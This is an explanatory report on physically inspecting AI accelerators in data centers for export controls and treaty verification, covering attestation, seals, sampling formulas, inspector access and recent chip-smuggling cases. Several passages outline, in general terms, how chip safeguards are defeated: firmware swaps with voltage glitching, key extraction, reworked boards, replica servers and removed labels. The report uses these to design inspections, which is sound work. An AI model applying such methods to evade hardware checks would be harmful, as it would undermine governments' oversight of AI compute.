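# Physically inspecting AI accelerators inside operating data centers

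## What a chip inspection checks, and what inspectors find on site

AI accelerators are processors built for the arithmetic of machine learning. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and Google designs its own, called TPUs. Companies that train and run large AI models install thousands of these chips in data centers. Because only a few firms design and make them, governments and researchers see the chips as a possible way to regulate AI. The United States already restricts their export. Under any such rule, someone has to check whether the chips in a particular building match what their owner has declared, and the most direct way is to inspect them on site.

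Inspectors on site can try to determine whether the declared chips are there, whether they are the chips named on the declaration rather than older models, empty casings or units from another shipment, and whether anyone has altered them.

Checking that the chips are present is largely a matter of counting and paperwork. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a procedure in which the company submits an inventory with serial numbers and a map of its racks before the visit. Inspectors then read the serial numbers on a random sample of devices and compare them with the inventory and with government records. The check can be no more reliable than those records. US export filings show how many chips a buyer has received over time, which may differ a good deal from the number in one building at the time of a visit. Inspectors without a reliable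 list can still catch a gross mismatch, such as a site too small to hold the chips its owner bought.

A sticker alone doesn't establish a chip's identity. Many recent AI chips support attestation, which relies on a secret key held in the chip. When powered on, the chip uses the key to sign a reply that proves which chip it is and reports the state of its firmware, the low-level code that starts and manages the hardware. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers as a quick screen and using attestation as the stronger but slower confirmation. Attestation depends on the key staying secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake a chip's reported location. The stolen key could also let other hardware pass for the chip.

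It is hardest to establish whether a chip has been altered. A genuine chip can be in the right rack and carry the right number, yet have changed firmware or a modified circuit board. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a common attack in which the attacker replaces the firmware, then disturbs the supply voltage at the exact moment the chip checks the firmware's signature, so that the check passes by mistake. An attestation reply from such a chip might look normal. Inspectors would have to look for physical traces instead, such as broken seals or reworked boards, and might have to compare the silicon with a reference chip that all sides accept as unaltered. If someone altered the chip before it left the factory, only that comparison could reveal the change.

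### Why anyone would ask

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, requires a license to ship advanced AI chips to China. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send servers there without one. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the group bought the servers through a company in Southeast Asia and shipped them on to China. It then allegedly staged thousands of non-working replicas for the manufacturer's auditors and relabeled some of them with serial-number stickers for a Commerce Department inspection. If these allegations are true, an inspector who only counted machines and read labels could have missed the diversion.

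Chip inspections would matter more under an agreement between governments. Suppose the United States and China each promise not to train any model with more than a fixed amount of computation. Scher and Thiergart work through roughly this case. Each side would first locate the other's AI chips, then rule out the facilities that could not support a large training run, and then check that the rest were not running one. Inspectors would need to confirm that chips are still in their declared building, because a chip that has been moved can do forbidden work elsewhere. They would also need to check for tampering, because a monitoring device attached to a chip is worthless once someone has secretly disabled it. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data center computation today but could after about five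 years of serious effort.

Inspectors who visit only declared data centers can miss hidden ones. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the early system for verifying nuclear non-proliferation concentrated on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Even a flawless inspection of one data center gives no information about a second, hidden one, unless chips that should be in the first are missing.

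### Safeguards that can fail, and why they are still worth having

Some researchers would rather build the checking into the hardware. The most developed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which each AI chip sits in a sealed enclosure with a small "guarantee processor", which can produce verifiable claims about how the owner has used the chip. An attempt to open the enclosure triggers a sensor and wipes the secret keys. As an option, it can also blow microscopic fuses that disable the chip.

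Such enclosures are good but probably not enough on their own. Petrie and Aarne conclude from the public literature that the best ones are very hard to get past, but that a nation-state could likely do it, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, see severe security problems with on-chip features in general, including suppliers that one side does not trust. The idea would have to wait for much better hardware if a safeguard had to be unbeatable to be useful.

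An enclosure that can be beaten is still useful if tampering leaves a mark and someone later looks for it. Petrie and Aarne distinguish two uses. To verify what an owner has already done with its chips, the enclosure only needs to be tamper-evident, meaning that it shows interference afterwards but doesn't prevent it. To guarantee what the owner will do in future, the enclosure must also disable the chip before an attacker can get around the rule. A tamper-evident enclosure is simpler to build, since it probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism, but it deters tampering only if someone inspects it. In a companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) therefore propose a registry of chips and their owners, from which inspectors would pick devices at random and examine them for signs of tampering.

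Random sampling works best against large violations. Someone who wants to train a big model in secret needs many chips and has to defeat the safeguard on each, leaving traces every time, so even a modest sample has a fair chance of including a tampered chip. Aarne and Petrie add that devices could log when they lose power, and the owner would have to explain every gap, since a chip is easiest to tamper with while it is off.

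Random inspections work much less well against threats that require only a few chips. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that an attacker might copy a powerful model out of protected hardware after compromising a single device. A random inspection would probably miss that device, and finding it six months later would not undo the theft. To stop this kind of attack, the enclosure has to respond to tampering immediately. Inspections also deter tampering only if discovery has consequences, which depends on governments rather than on better seals.

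Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist. This seems right for locating chips, even those with no built-in safeguards, since inspectors can count them and cameras can monitor the doors. But inspectors cannot see what a chip computed before they arrived. That requires a record made at the time, by the chip or by a device attached to it, and inspectors then have to check that nobody has tampered with the recorder.

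### From the fence to the chip

From outside, a data center looks like a large warehouse with an unusual amount of electrical and cooling equipment. Its data halls hold long rows of racks, which are cabinets of computing equipment. In the newest AI installations, the accelerators in a rack exchange data so quickly that software can treat them almost as one processor, so the whole rack is a single machine, called a rack-scale system. Tom's Hardware visited an Nvidia engineering laboratory and described a reference rack of this kind with 72 of the company's Rubin GPUs and 36 conventional processors. Power and coolant lines crowd the back of the rack, and liquid cools the whole rack.

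The rack holds sliding units called compute trays. Each tray carries several accelerators along with their processors, cooling plates and connectors. Each accelerator is a package in which the processor silicon sits beside stacks of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory, that hold the model and the data while the chip works on them. Engineers put the memory that close because distance reduces speed. According to Petrie and Aarne, data in Nvidia's H100, an older accelerator, moves at about 3 terabytes per second between processor and memory, 900 gigabytes per second over the fast links to neighboring accelerators, and 128 gigabytes per second over the connection to the wider network.

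An inspector standing in the aisle can see little of this layout, only enough to count racks and read labels. To see the chip package, someone has to disconnect and slide out a tray and then remove a cooling plate. This work has its own risks in a liquid-cooled rack.

Sites are also very large. In 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* that the operator of a campus in Malaysia had reassigned one tenant's power allotment of roughly 65 megawatts (the article gives both 64.8 and 68.4). Petrie and Aarne say an Nvidia B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. At that rate, 65 megawatts could power at most about 54,000 chips, or 750 racks of 72. The actual number would be lower because other processors, network switches and cooling also need power. The biggest training campuses draw many times as much power as this one tenant was allotted.

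The chips in an operating data center are usually busy, and how much an inspection disrupts depends on the work they are doing. One accelerator can't train a large model alone, so engineers divide the work among thousands. In synchronous training, each chip computes its share of a step, and the chips combine their results to update the model before the next step begins. One chip that drops out can therefore stop the whole job. To limit the damage, operators periodically save a checkpoint, a copy of the training state from which a stopped job can restart. The chips then have to redo only the work done since the last checkpoint. Operators may also keep warm spares, which are working servers left idle so that they can replace any taken out of a job.

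An inspector who pulls a tray without warning could thus make the operator lose far more than the use of that tray. With some notice, the operator can save a checkpoint, bring in a spare and move the server's work elsewhere before anyone switches it off. The disruption also depends on how the chips are wired together. Petrie and Aarne note that a system like Nvidia's 72-GPU rack, where every chip connects through a central hub, can work around a failed device more easily than Google's TPU grid, where one dead chip complicates the routing of data. Removing a chip that answers users' queries mostly means a little less capacity, because these chips typically work alone or in small groups.

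### The parties, and what they have done so far

The Malaysian campus also shows how many parties can have a stake in one rack. Bridge Data Centers, owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, is the operator, which means it runs the building. The tenant was Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had bought up to $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips and came under US investigation over suspected smuggling to China. A company like Megaspeed owns chips and rents computing time on them to cloud customers, who may never learn which building their work runs in. Nvidia designed the chips, Malaysia is the host state, and BIS was the inspecting body.

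The parties to an inspection want different things. The operator wants no downtime and no strangers near other tenants' equipment. The chip owner wants its hardware back in working order, while the cloud customer cares most about keeping the models and data in the chip's memory secret. The chip designer guards its blueprints, which inspectors would want for comparison when looking for alterations, and it has a commercial reason to hope that its customers pass. The host state weighs its sovereignty and its investors against the wishes of the government asking for the inspection. Malaysia's trade minister told the *Financial Times* that Washington wanted his country to monitor every shipment involving Nvidia chips and make sure that servers reached their intended data centers (relayed in The Star, *Malaysia to tighten semiconductor regulations, monitor chip movements*, 2025). The state of Johor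 alone had drawn more than $25 billion of data center investment in 18 months. No visit can happen without the host state's consent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) classes data center inspections among the methods that a state can refuse.

Organizations other than governments could also carry out inspections. Avellar and Grunewald would let accredited private auditors inspect for BIS, although no accreditation scheme exists yet. A treaty might also create an international inspectorate. Chip designers already make site visits. In a statement printed in Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* (2025), Nvidia said that it had repeatedly visited Megaspeed's facilities and confirmed that the GPUs were where they should be. BIS officials who visited Megaspeed's Malaysian site in late 2024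 reportedly found that servers that should have been running were still in their shipping crates, a problem that a count alone would have missed because the servers were present.

Officials and companies have so far done little more than count chips, locate them and read their labels. Avellar and Grunewald rate this kind of on-site inspection as an established method. Checking installed chips for tampering is still mostly a proposal. Baker offers a hypothetical scheme adapted from nuclear inspections, and Aarne and Petrie plan for hardware that nobody has yet deployed. Baker and colleagues caution that many of the technologies involved still need to be built or seriously tested against attack. The nearest official requirement applies before chips are installed. In a rule that took effect on January 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security made independent testing in the United States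 one of the conditions for exporting certain chips to China. The testers verify the chips' performance specifications, and because they do so before export, their tests can't detect tampering after installation.

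## Choosing how deeply to inspect and how many chips to sample

An inspector looking for tampering has to decide how closely to examine each chip and how many to examine. Reading a label disturbs nothing, so inspectors can read hundreds in one visit, but labels give almost no evidence about tampering. Cutting a chip open in a laboratory can expose a change in the silicon but destroys the chip.

### Six depths of inspection

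The lightest inspection is to count racks and read serial numbers while the machines keep running. A match with the inventory shows that objects with the right labels are in the right place, but not what is inside them. Workers can also remove labels, and prosecutors claim that some did so with hair dryers in the server-smuggling case (Singh, Freifeld and Nellis, 2026, *US charges three tied to Super Micro Computer with helping smuggle billions*). Inspectors can read labels over a video link, which costs less than a visit, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that a video inspection is easier to stage, for instance with synthetic footage.

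A dummy can't answer an attestation request. The check doesn't require opening or unplugging anything, although some operators may need to pause the job briefly. A valid reply can also show that the chip has the latest security updates, according to the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*. Inspectors still have to confirm that the reply came from the chip in front of them, since an operator could pass the request over the network to a genuine chip in another building. Attestation also misses much of the circuit board. Two digital chips can authenticate each other and encrypt what passes between them, but power regulators and other analog parts can't take part in cryptography, as Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor explain in *SoK*, a review of more than fifty attacks on circuit boards. Someone could therefore rework the power supply next to an accelerator,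 and the accelerator might still give valid replies.

A seal check shows whether anyone has opened a cabinet, tray or casing since a trusted person closed it, but not what happened before then. A skilled attacker may be able to copy the seal or restore it after opening. Inspectors can examine a seal on a rack door or the front of a tray while the chips are running, but they have to stop the machine and pull out the tray to see a seal on the chip package. Nuclear inspectors have long used seals, and Baker reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear facilities, verified 25,000 of them in 2019 and 2020.

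Inspectors have to take a tray out of the rack to see its circuit board, which stops every accelerator on the tray and may disturb the rest of a rack-scale system. They can then look for added, missing or swapped components and for reworked solder. Much tampering is likely to be on the board, because its features are a hundred to a million times larger than those on a chip, as Harrison and colleagues point out, and an attacker needs only modest tools such as a soldering iron. An ordinary camera records part markings, colors and textures, but the pictures are of little use without pictures of an unaltered board, because datasheets rarely describe a part's appearance in enough detail and genuine parts vary. The camera also can't see chip packages under their cooling plates or parts hidden between the layers of the board.

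Removing the accelerator module lets inspectors take it to an X-ray machine or a test bench. X-rays can show the wiring inside a board, the inside of a component and parts buried between layers, while electrical measurements can reveal changes that images miss. The operator has to shut down the tray to remove the module, and loses the module's capacity until it comes back or a spare replaces it. A clean result applies only to the moment of the test, since these methods don't protect the board afterward. They also can't rule out a change in the silicon.

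Only destructive examination can search the silicon thoroughly. A laboratory strips the chip layer by layer and compares its circuits with those of a reference chip. The operator loses the chip, and the result applies directly only to that chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of verification methods, cites an AI auditing framework by Brundage and colleagues that places destructive testing of hardware samples in the highest of four levels, together with short-notice inspections and continuous monitoring. Brundage and colleagues judged the highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

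### What a tamper-evident enclosure would save

Inspectors could avoid opening most trays if the sealed flexHEG enclosures worked as intended. For verification, Petrie and Aarne ask only that the enclosures be tamper-evident, because it is enough that nobody can tamper with a large number of devices undetected. An attacker may be able to get into an enclosure, as long as it is hard to open and reseal many of them without leaving a trace.

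If inspectors, or a manufacturer they trust, checked the hardware before closing the enclosure, the inspectors do not need to look inside as long as the enclosure stays intact. They examine a casing instead of a circuit board, so they do not need reference pictures of the board and do not see the chip designer's layout. If the enclosure surrounds a whole tray or rack, the chips may be able to keep running during the inspection.

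Petrie and Aarne also describe an enclosure that inspectors could test electronically. A conductive mesh runs through its wall, and the device derives a secret key from the mesh's electrical properties, which are unique to each enclosure. Engineers call this a physically unclonable function. Cutting into the wall changes those properties, so the device can no longer produce the key or sign an attestation reply. A valid signature would therefore be evidence that the wall is unbroken. The design is vulnerable when the device regenerates the key, because the key then passes through circuits that an attacker with fine enough probes might read.

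Choosing the size of the enclosure is harder. It could surround a chip, a board, a tray or a rack. A larger enclosure is probably faster to design because it doesn't have to fit closely around a particular chip, but it holds more parts that can fail, and every repair means opening it. If, for illustration, 2% of accelerators needed attention each year, about 8% of enclosures with four accelerators would need opening in that time, compared with about 77% of those with 72. An inspector has to be present at each opening, or the seal loses its value as evidence. Operators could avoid some repairs by building in spare accelerators and leaving failed ones in place.

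Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but argue that doing this to a large fraction of a data center's accelerators without detection would probably be difficult. That is plausible as long as each enclosure takes slow, skilled work to open. If someone found a quick method, an attacker could practice it on spare enclosures and then use it across the site. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a more cautious system, which depends on guards, access controls and inspection and doesn't rely on seals or signing keys alone.

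Presenters at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) described a tamper-responsive mechanism that destroys an AI accelerator when it detects a break-in, and called it immediately deployable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) still lists tamper-proof enclosures for accelerators among proposed solutions. A tamper-responsive mechanism would complicate inspection because opening the enclosure could destroy the chip.

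### How many chips to examine

Even with good seals, inspectors can't check every chip in a large data center. Baker outlines "tampering detection inspections", in which inspectors name a random sample of chips by their unique identifiers, the operator gives access to them, and the inspectors check those chips for tampering. Baker also gives a formula for the size of the sample. Without its factor for how often inspections take place, it reads:

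n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

Here N is the number of chips, M is the number of altered chips, p is the desired chance of finding at least one altered chip, and n is the number of chips to examine.

The formula comes from working out how likely a sample is to miss every altered chip. If 1% of the chips are altered, one random pick has a 99% chance of landing on a good one. Two picks both miss with probability 0.99 × 0.99, and n picks all miss with probability 0.99 to the power n. An inspector who wants a 90% chance of at least one hit needs that probability to fall to 10%, which takes 230 picks. For a site with 100,000 chips, the formula gives these samples:

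| Altered chips | Share of the site | Sample for a 90% chance | Sample for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 230 | 459 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 2,302 | 4,603 |

The calculation assumes that inspectors return each chip to the pool and might draw it again. Real inspectors wouldn't do this, so the formula slightly overstates how many chips they need to examine. With 100 altered chips, they would need to examine about 2,275, not 2,302. The difference becomes large only when almost no chips are altered. To have a 90% chance of finding a single altered chip among 100,000, inspectors would have to examine 90,000.

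The required sample size depends on the share of chips that are altered and hardly at all on the size of the site. If 1% of its chips are altered, a site with a million chips also needs a sample of 230. But a cheater needs a certain number of chips for the forbidden work, regardless of the site's size. If 1,000 are enough, they make up 1% of a site with 100,000 chips but only 0.1% of a site with a million, so the larger site needs a sample ten times as large. Inspectors therefore have to decide first how many altered chips would matter. In a rough 2023 estimate, Baker assumed that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year. Each newer accelerator does more work, so an agreement written today would probably have to assume fewer.

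If all 230 chips in a sample pass, the inspectors would probably have found an altered chip if 1% or more of the site's chips had been altered. This doesn't mean there is a 90% chance that the site is clean. The site could still contain 50 altered chips, which a sample of that size would miss about nine times in ten.

Inspectors can also overestimate their chance of catching a cheater if they count every chip on an opened tray as a separate pick. Suppose each tray holds four accelerators and inspectors open 58 trays, checking all 232 chips. If the cheater altered no more than one chip per tray, this works about as well as 230 separate picks. If the cheater altered whole trays, the inspectors have made only 58 separate picks, and their chance of finding an altered chip drops from about 90% to 44%. Whole trays seem more likely, since a cheater who has gone to the trouble of pulling out a tray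 would want to alter every chip on it.

### When inspectors miss what they examine

These figures assume that inspectors recognize every altered chip they examine. If they recognize only half, a 1% share of altered chips counts as 0.5% in the formula, and a 90% chance of finding at least one requires sampling about 460 chips instead of about 230.

Doubling the sample helps only if inspectors miss altered chips by chance. If they overlook half of them because a trace is faint or the light is poor, sampling more chips or taking a second look will make up for it. But they may instead miss half because their method can't detect some kinds of alteration. A cheater who learns which kinds those are will use them on every chip. The recognition rate then drops to zero, and only a deeper examination will help, however many chips are sampled.

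Nobody has good figures for how often inspectors recognize an altered chip when they examine one. Harrison and colleagues found few studies that measured how much a realistic attack disturbs a circuit board or how well the available methods detect it. Researchers typically report which test cases their method caught, and different teams use different cases, so it is hard to tell how well any method would work against a real attacker. An inspectorate could measure its own recognition rate by having a separate team alter some chips and add them to the samples without telling the inspectors.

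Such trials would also show how often inspectors raise false alarms. A method sensitive enough to detect a small modification may also react to ordinary manufacturing differences. If inspectors wrongly flag 1% of untouched chips, a sample of 2,302 produces about 23 false alarms. If 0.1% of the chips at a site are altered, the same sample contains only two or three altered chips. Inspectors would have to examine all the flagged chips more deeply to tell which ones were altered.

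### Drawing the sample

The sample-size arithmetic doesn't hold if the operator chooses the chips. An operator that has altered 1,000 of its 100,000 chips could give inspectors thousands of unaltered ones to examine. The inspectors therefore have to draw the sample themselves, by a method the operator can't predict. The operator may also worry that inspectors will pick the chips of a customer they want to spy on. One solution is for each side to write down a random number in secret, then for both to reveal their numbers at the same time and combine them to select the chips, so that neither side controls the draw.

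The operator also must not be able to excuse chips from the sample. If 1% of chips are altered, a sample of 230 contains two or three altered chips on average, so an operator that can declare three chips broken, busy or away for repair could hide all the altered ones. A chip that the operator can't produce should count as unexplained until inspectors have seen it. Baker suggests that sites might have to keep chips for a minimum period between receiving and shipping them. Otherwise an operator could always claim that it had just shipped the requested chips.

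Inspectors have to draw the sample late, ideally when they are on site. An operator that knew the selected serial numbers a week ahead could swap the altered chips for good ones or restore the original parts. The operator can know that inspectors will arrive on Tuesday without knowing which 230 chips they will ask for. Baker would also have inspectors watch the exits during the visit, so that nobody can move hardware out of a room before they reach it.

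Inspectors first need a complete inventory. A random sample is drawn only from the chips on the list, so however large it is, it can't include altered chips that the operator never declared. In Baker's scheme, inspectors pick identifiers from the inventory and ask to see those chips. They also count the chips in the server rooms, check some of their identifiers against the inventory, and search areas that supposedly hold no chips. Baker and colleagues would extend the checks from manufacture to destruction by verifying the location and owner of random samples of chips.

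Listing irrelevant chips can also increase the sample that inspectors need. If an operator declares 100,000 obsolete chips alongside 100,000 modern ones, the share of chips that have been altered halves, so the required sample doubles. Inspectors can avoid this by sampling the chip types that matter for the agreement separately from the rest.

### Many shallow checks and a few deep ones

Deep examinations are expensive and shallow ones miss things, so a practical plan uses both. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a version of this for export controls. Trusted servers measure how long a chip takes to answer them, which gives a maximum distance between the chip and the servers, and officials arrange a video or on-site inspection only when something looks wrong. This suits an agency with a small budget because the remote check costs relatively little and visits are expensive.

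A plan to detect tampering at a site with 100,000 chips might start with attestation of every chip, which software can largely automate. Inspectors would then draw 460 chips and check their seals. That gives a 90% chance of finding at least one altered chip if 1% are altered and inspectors recognize half of those they see. They would open the tray of any chip that looked suspicious and, if necessary, send the chip to a laboratory. They would pick another 22 chips at random for deep examination, whether or not anything looked wrong.

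An inspectorate short of money would be tempted to drop those 22 deep examinations. Without them, a chip with an alteration that left the seal and attestation reply looking normal would never reach a laboratory. The 22 examinations have a 90% chance of including a chip altered this way if 10% of the chips are, but only about a 20% chance if 1% are.

How serious this gap is depends on where the tampering happens. Someone who alters installed chips has to open each enclosure and will usually work on the circuit board, because altering silicon costs far more. This tampering is the most likely to leave traces that a seal check can find. A change made in the factory leaves the seal intact but may affect many chips at once. Petrie and Aarne note that building the guarantee processor into the main chip would make it harder for a factory to leave it out of some chips, because the same mask, the template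 for printing circuits, would produce both. By the same reasoning, a malicious change to a mask ends up in every chip printed from it. If half of the chips at a site came from an altered mask, a random sample of four would have a 94% chance of including at least one of them. A factory that made a small altered batch for one customer would be much harder to catch.

The plan assumes that cheating takes many chips, that the inventory is complete, that tampering usually breaks a seal, and that inspectors know roughly how often they would notice it. The assumption about seals is the furthest from current practice. Petrie and Aarne think that seals and cameras from nuclear monitoring could be fairly simple to adapt, so inspectors could start by sealing ordinary trays. But a seal gives no evidence about what happened before it was applied. For chips already in service, inspectors would first have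 to open the trays and examine the hardware inside.

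## Getting inspectors into the building: authority, notice and escorts

An inspector's right to enter a data center can come from a condition on an export license, a sales contract or a treaty. A BIS officer has no police powers in Malaysia or Singapore. Avellar and Grunewald note that US export law still applies to chips after they are exported, so a foreign company that illegally resells them is liable, but that tracing the chips through the company's records and buildings may be impractical unless the company's government cooperates.

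### Who can demand entry

An export license gives the US government direct leverage over a foreign buyer that needs the chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (Pietsch 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). A license could also include a right of inspection. New rules from November 2026 let BIS impose conditions on more buyers by requiring a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). If a licensed buyer turns inspectors away, the United States can refuse the next shipment, though that threat is weaker against a company that already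 owns all the chips it wants.

A seller can also write site visits into its contracts. It has a legal reason to want them, because an exporter that notices a warning sign and sells anyway may be breaking the law. In a letter to Nvidia, the Senate Banking Committee quoted official guidance that such a seller risks being found to have had "knowledge" of the violation.

Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed show how weak a seller's access can be. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had repeatedly visited the company and found its GPUs in place. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, later claimed that Nvidia had "counted every one", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. But in December 2026 he told a Senate committee that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's checks, and that Nvidia got the impression Megaspeed didn't want anyone to look at all the boxes. The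 Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia's top lawyer then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list.

Even the block may not have stopped the supply. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm*, relaying a *New York Times* investigation, dates the block to June 2025, but shipping records indicate that more than $800 million of Nvidia hardware reached a Megaspeed subsidiary in Malaysia between October 2025 and February 2026. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof that it smuggled chips. Still, a right to inspect achieves little if a company can refuse inspection and keep receiving hardware.

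A treaty binds governments, so each government has to pass a law requiring its companies to admit inspectors. The United States did this for the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons and allows international inspectors to visit chemical plants. If a plant's owner refuses a routine inspection, the US government can ask a judge for an administrative search warrant. An AI treaty with similar national laws would give inspectors the right to enter a data center even if the company has no plans to buy more chips.

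The right to inspect, whatever its source, has to bind whoever controls physical access to the chips. Megaspeed owned the chips in its Malaysian data center, but Bridge Data Centers ran the building. If a license condition binds only the chip owner, the operator can still refuse to let inspectors in. Even an operator that admits them may not have a key to a tenant's locked cage, so the lease between operator and tenant would also need an inspection clause.

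### Access terms BIS has already written

The BIS Data Center Validated End User program lets approved companies receive restricted chips at foreign data centers without a separate license for each shipment. Under conditions published in January 2025, a company must account for its advanced chips at each facility every February 1 and August 1, including any it has lost, damaged, moved or resold. It must keep records for five years, hand them over on request and cooperate when BIS audits its records and facilities. It must also vet anyone who enters the data center without an escort and install mechanisms that detect and defeat tampering. A company that breaks the terms can lose its status worldwide.

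The terms do not specify the notice period, the team size, the permitted tools or whether inspectors may open a server. BIS and the operator would have to settle these points before a visit or dispute them when the inspectors arrive.

These conditions probably do not bind anyone today. They came with a broader rule on the worldwide distribution of AI chips, and in May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind that rule and told BIS staff not to enforce it. The program itself dates from October 2024 and appears to continue in its earlier form, since Avellar and Grunewald, writing in 2026, still describe inventory logs and half-yearly reports as existing duties of its members. The January 2025 terms are therefore more useful as a model for future license conditions.

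### From the request to the signed report

Avellar and Grunewald divide an on-site inspection into a document review, an inventory check, the collection of photographs and digital evidence, and a written report. BIS or an accredited auditor could carry out each step. The visit could be scheduled or unannounced, depending on the risk and the company's record. Their procedure leaves many practical details open, and the arms-control treaties contain tested answers to some of them.

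Along with the inventory and rack map, the company sends its export license, its statement of how it will use the chips, and the shipping and receiving logs. It also sends a list of the names and credentials of everyone who will escort the inspectors. When the inspectors arrive, they check the people who meet them against that list.

The host also needs to know who is coming. Under INFCIRC/153, the model agreement that sets out the usual inspection rights of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the agency proposes inspectors by name and the state has 30 days to accept or reject them. The Chemical Weapons Convention also requires governments to issue approved inspectors with multiple-entry visas that last at least two years. Without such standing approval, inspectors couldn't arrive at a day's notice, because applying for a visa would reveal the visit in advance.

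On arrival, inspectors need a safety briefing. Data halls are loud and contain high-power electrical equipment, and the newest also have pressurized coolant lines. A host could stall by prolonging the briefing, so the Chemical Weapons Convention caps it at three hours.

Escorts protect both the operator and the inspectors. An operator can't let a stranger walk alone among its customers' machines, and an inspector with an escort has a witness if the operator later blames the team for a fault. But an escort can slow the team down or steer it away from a particular row. INFCIRC/153 lets the state's representatives accompany inspectors as long as the inspectors aren't delayed or impeded. In a data center, the operator's technicians would normally handle the equipment while the inspectors chose the machines and watched. If the team splits into pairs to cover several halls, the operator has to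 supply an escort and probably a technician for each pair.

For an inventory check, the team needs little more than a camera, a label reader and a computer that can send attestation requests. Operators may object to the computer because anything that connects to their network could carry malicious software. To address a similar concern, the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors use equipment from an approved list and lets the host examine that equipment when they enter the country. No such list exists for data center inspections.

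Photographs raise a similar conflict. Avellar and Grunewald would have auditors take pictures tagged with the time and location, screenshot the matching inventory records, and upload both to a BIS database. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host takes the pictures at the inspectors' request. The inspectors can demand another if the first doesn't show what they asked for, and each side keeps a copy. Having the host take the pictures gives it more control over what leaves the building. Data center operators would probably insist on this, since a picture of a rack can reveal more than a serial number.

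The final report in Avellar and Grunewald's procedure gives the number of chips checked, their serial numbers, any discrepancies, the company's explanations or proposed corrections, and recommendations for further action. BIS can use it when the company asks to renew its license. BIS or the auditor writes the report, and the procedure does not provide for the company to sign it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better arrangement. Within 24 hours after an inspection ends, the head of the team signs the preliminary findings and a representative of the host state countersigns them. The countersignature shows only that the host has seen the findings, so a host that disagrees with them has no reason to withhold it.

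A clean report from this procedure confirms that certain chips are in the declared building and that their identities match the records. It does not show that the chips are unaltered, because inspectors check the labels and stickers for tampering but not the tray seals, circuit boards or silicon. To look for tampering there, inspectors would need further rights in writing, including the right to choose a tray, have a technician pull it out, and take a part away for examination.

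### Seeing the machines run

The Super Micro case, a server-smuggling prosecution from March 2026, is the clearest warning against inspections that rely on appearances. Prosecutors allege that non-working replicas stood in for some of the roughly $510 million worth of servers involved. If so, everything the inspectors could see from the aisle matched the paperwork.

Inspectors therefore have to see that equipment works, and Avellar and Grunewald recommend that they physically probe it. A light on the front panel is poor evidence because it is easy to fake. A stronger test is to pick a machine at random and have it run a calculation that includes a number the inspector has just chosen. The operator's technician would first unplug the machine from the outside network so that no other computer could supply the answer. The operator would have to take the machine off its normal work during the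 test, and inspectors could test only a small part of the sample this way.

Inspectors can't run the test on uninstalled chips. The Korea Times reports that Huang told the senators Nvidia's chips often sat in boxes at data centers for weeks or months before anyone set them up. BIS officials reportedly had the same problem at Megaspeed in 2024. To keep operators from avoiding the test by leaving chips packed, inspectors could seal the boxes, record them as unverified and return once the chips are installed.

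Smugglers may move the hardware between visits. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* reports that Blackwell servers were found in Shanghai, and that their maker, Gigabyte, said it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. An inspector who saw them running in Malaysia one month would have had no evidence that they were still there the next.

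### What Nvidia's tracking software adds

Software that reports continuously could help cover the time between visits. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Customers can use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia also said it would continue to visit customers' sites after shipment to check that its products were still where the rules allow. It gave no figures for how many sites it visits, how often, or with how much notice.

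The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on its GPU servers. The agent collects data on each chip's condition and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia manages (Nvidia, 2026). The service lists the chips at the operator's sites and checks the integrity of the chips' firmware. Nvidia has published the agent's code so that customers can audit it.

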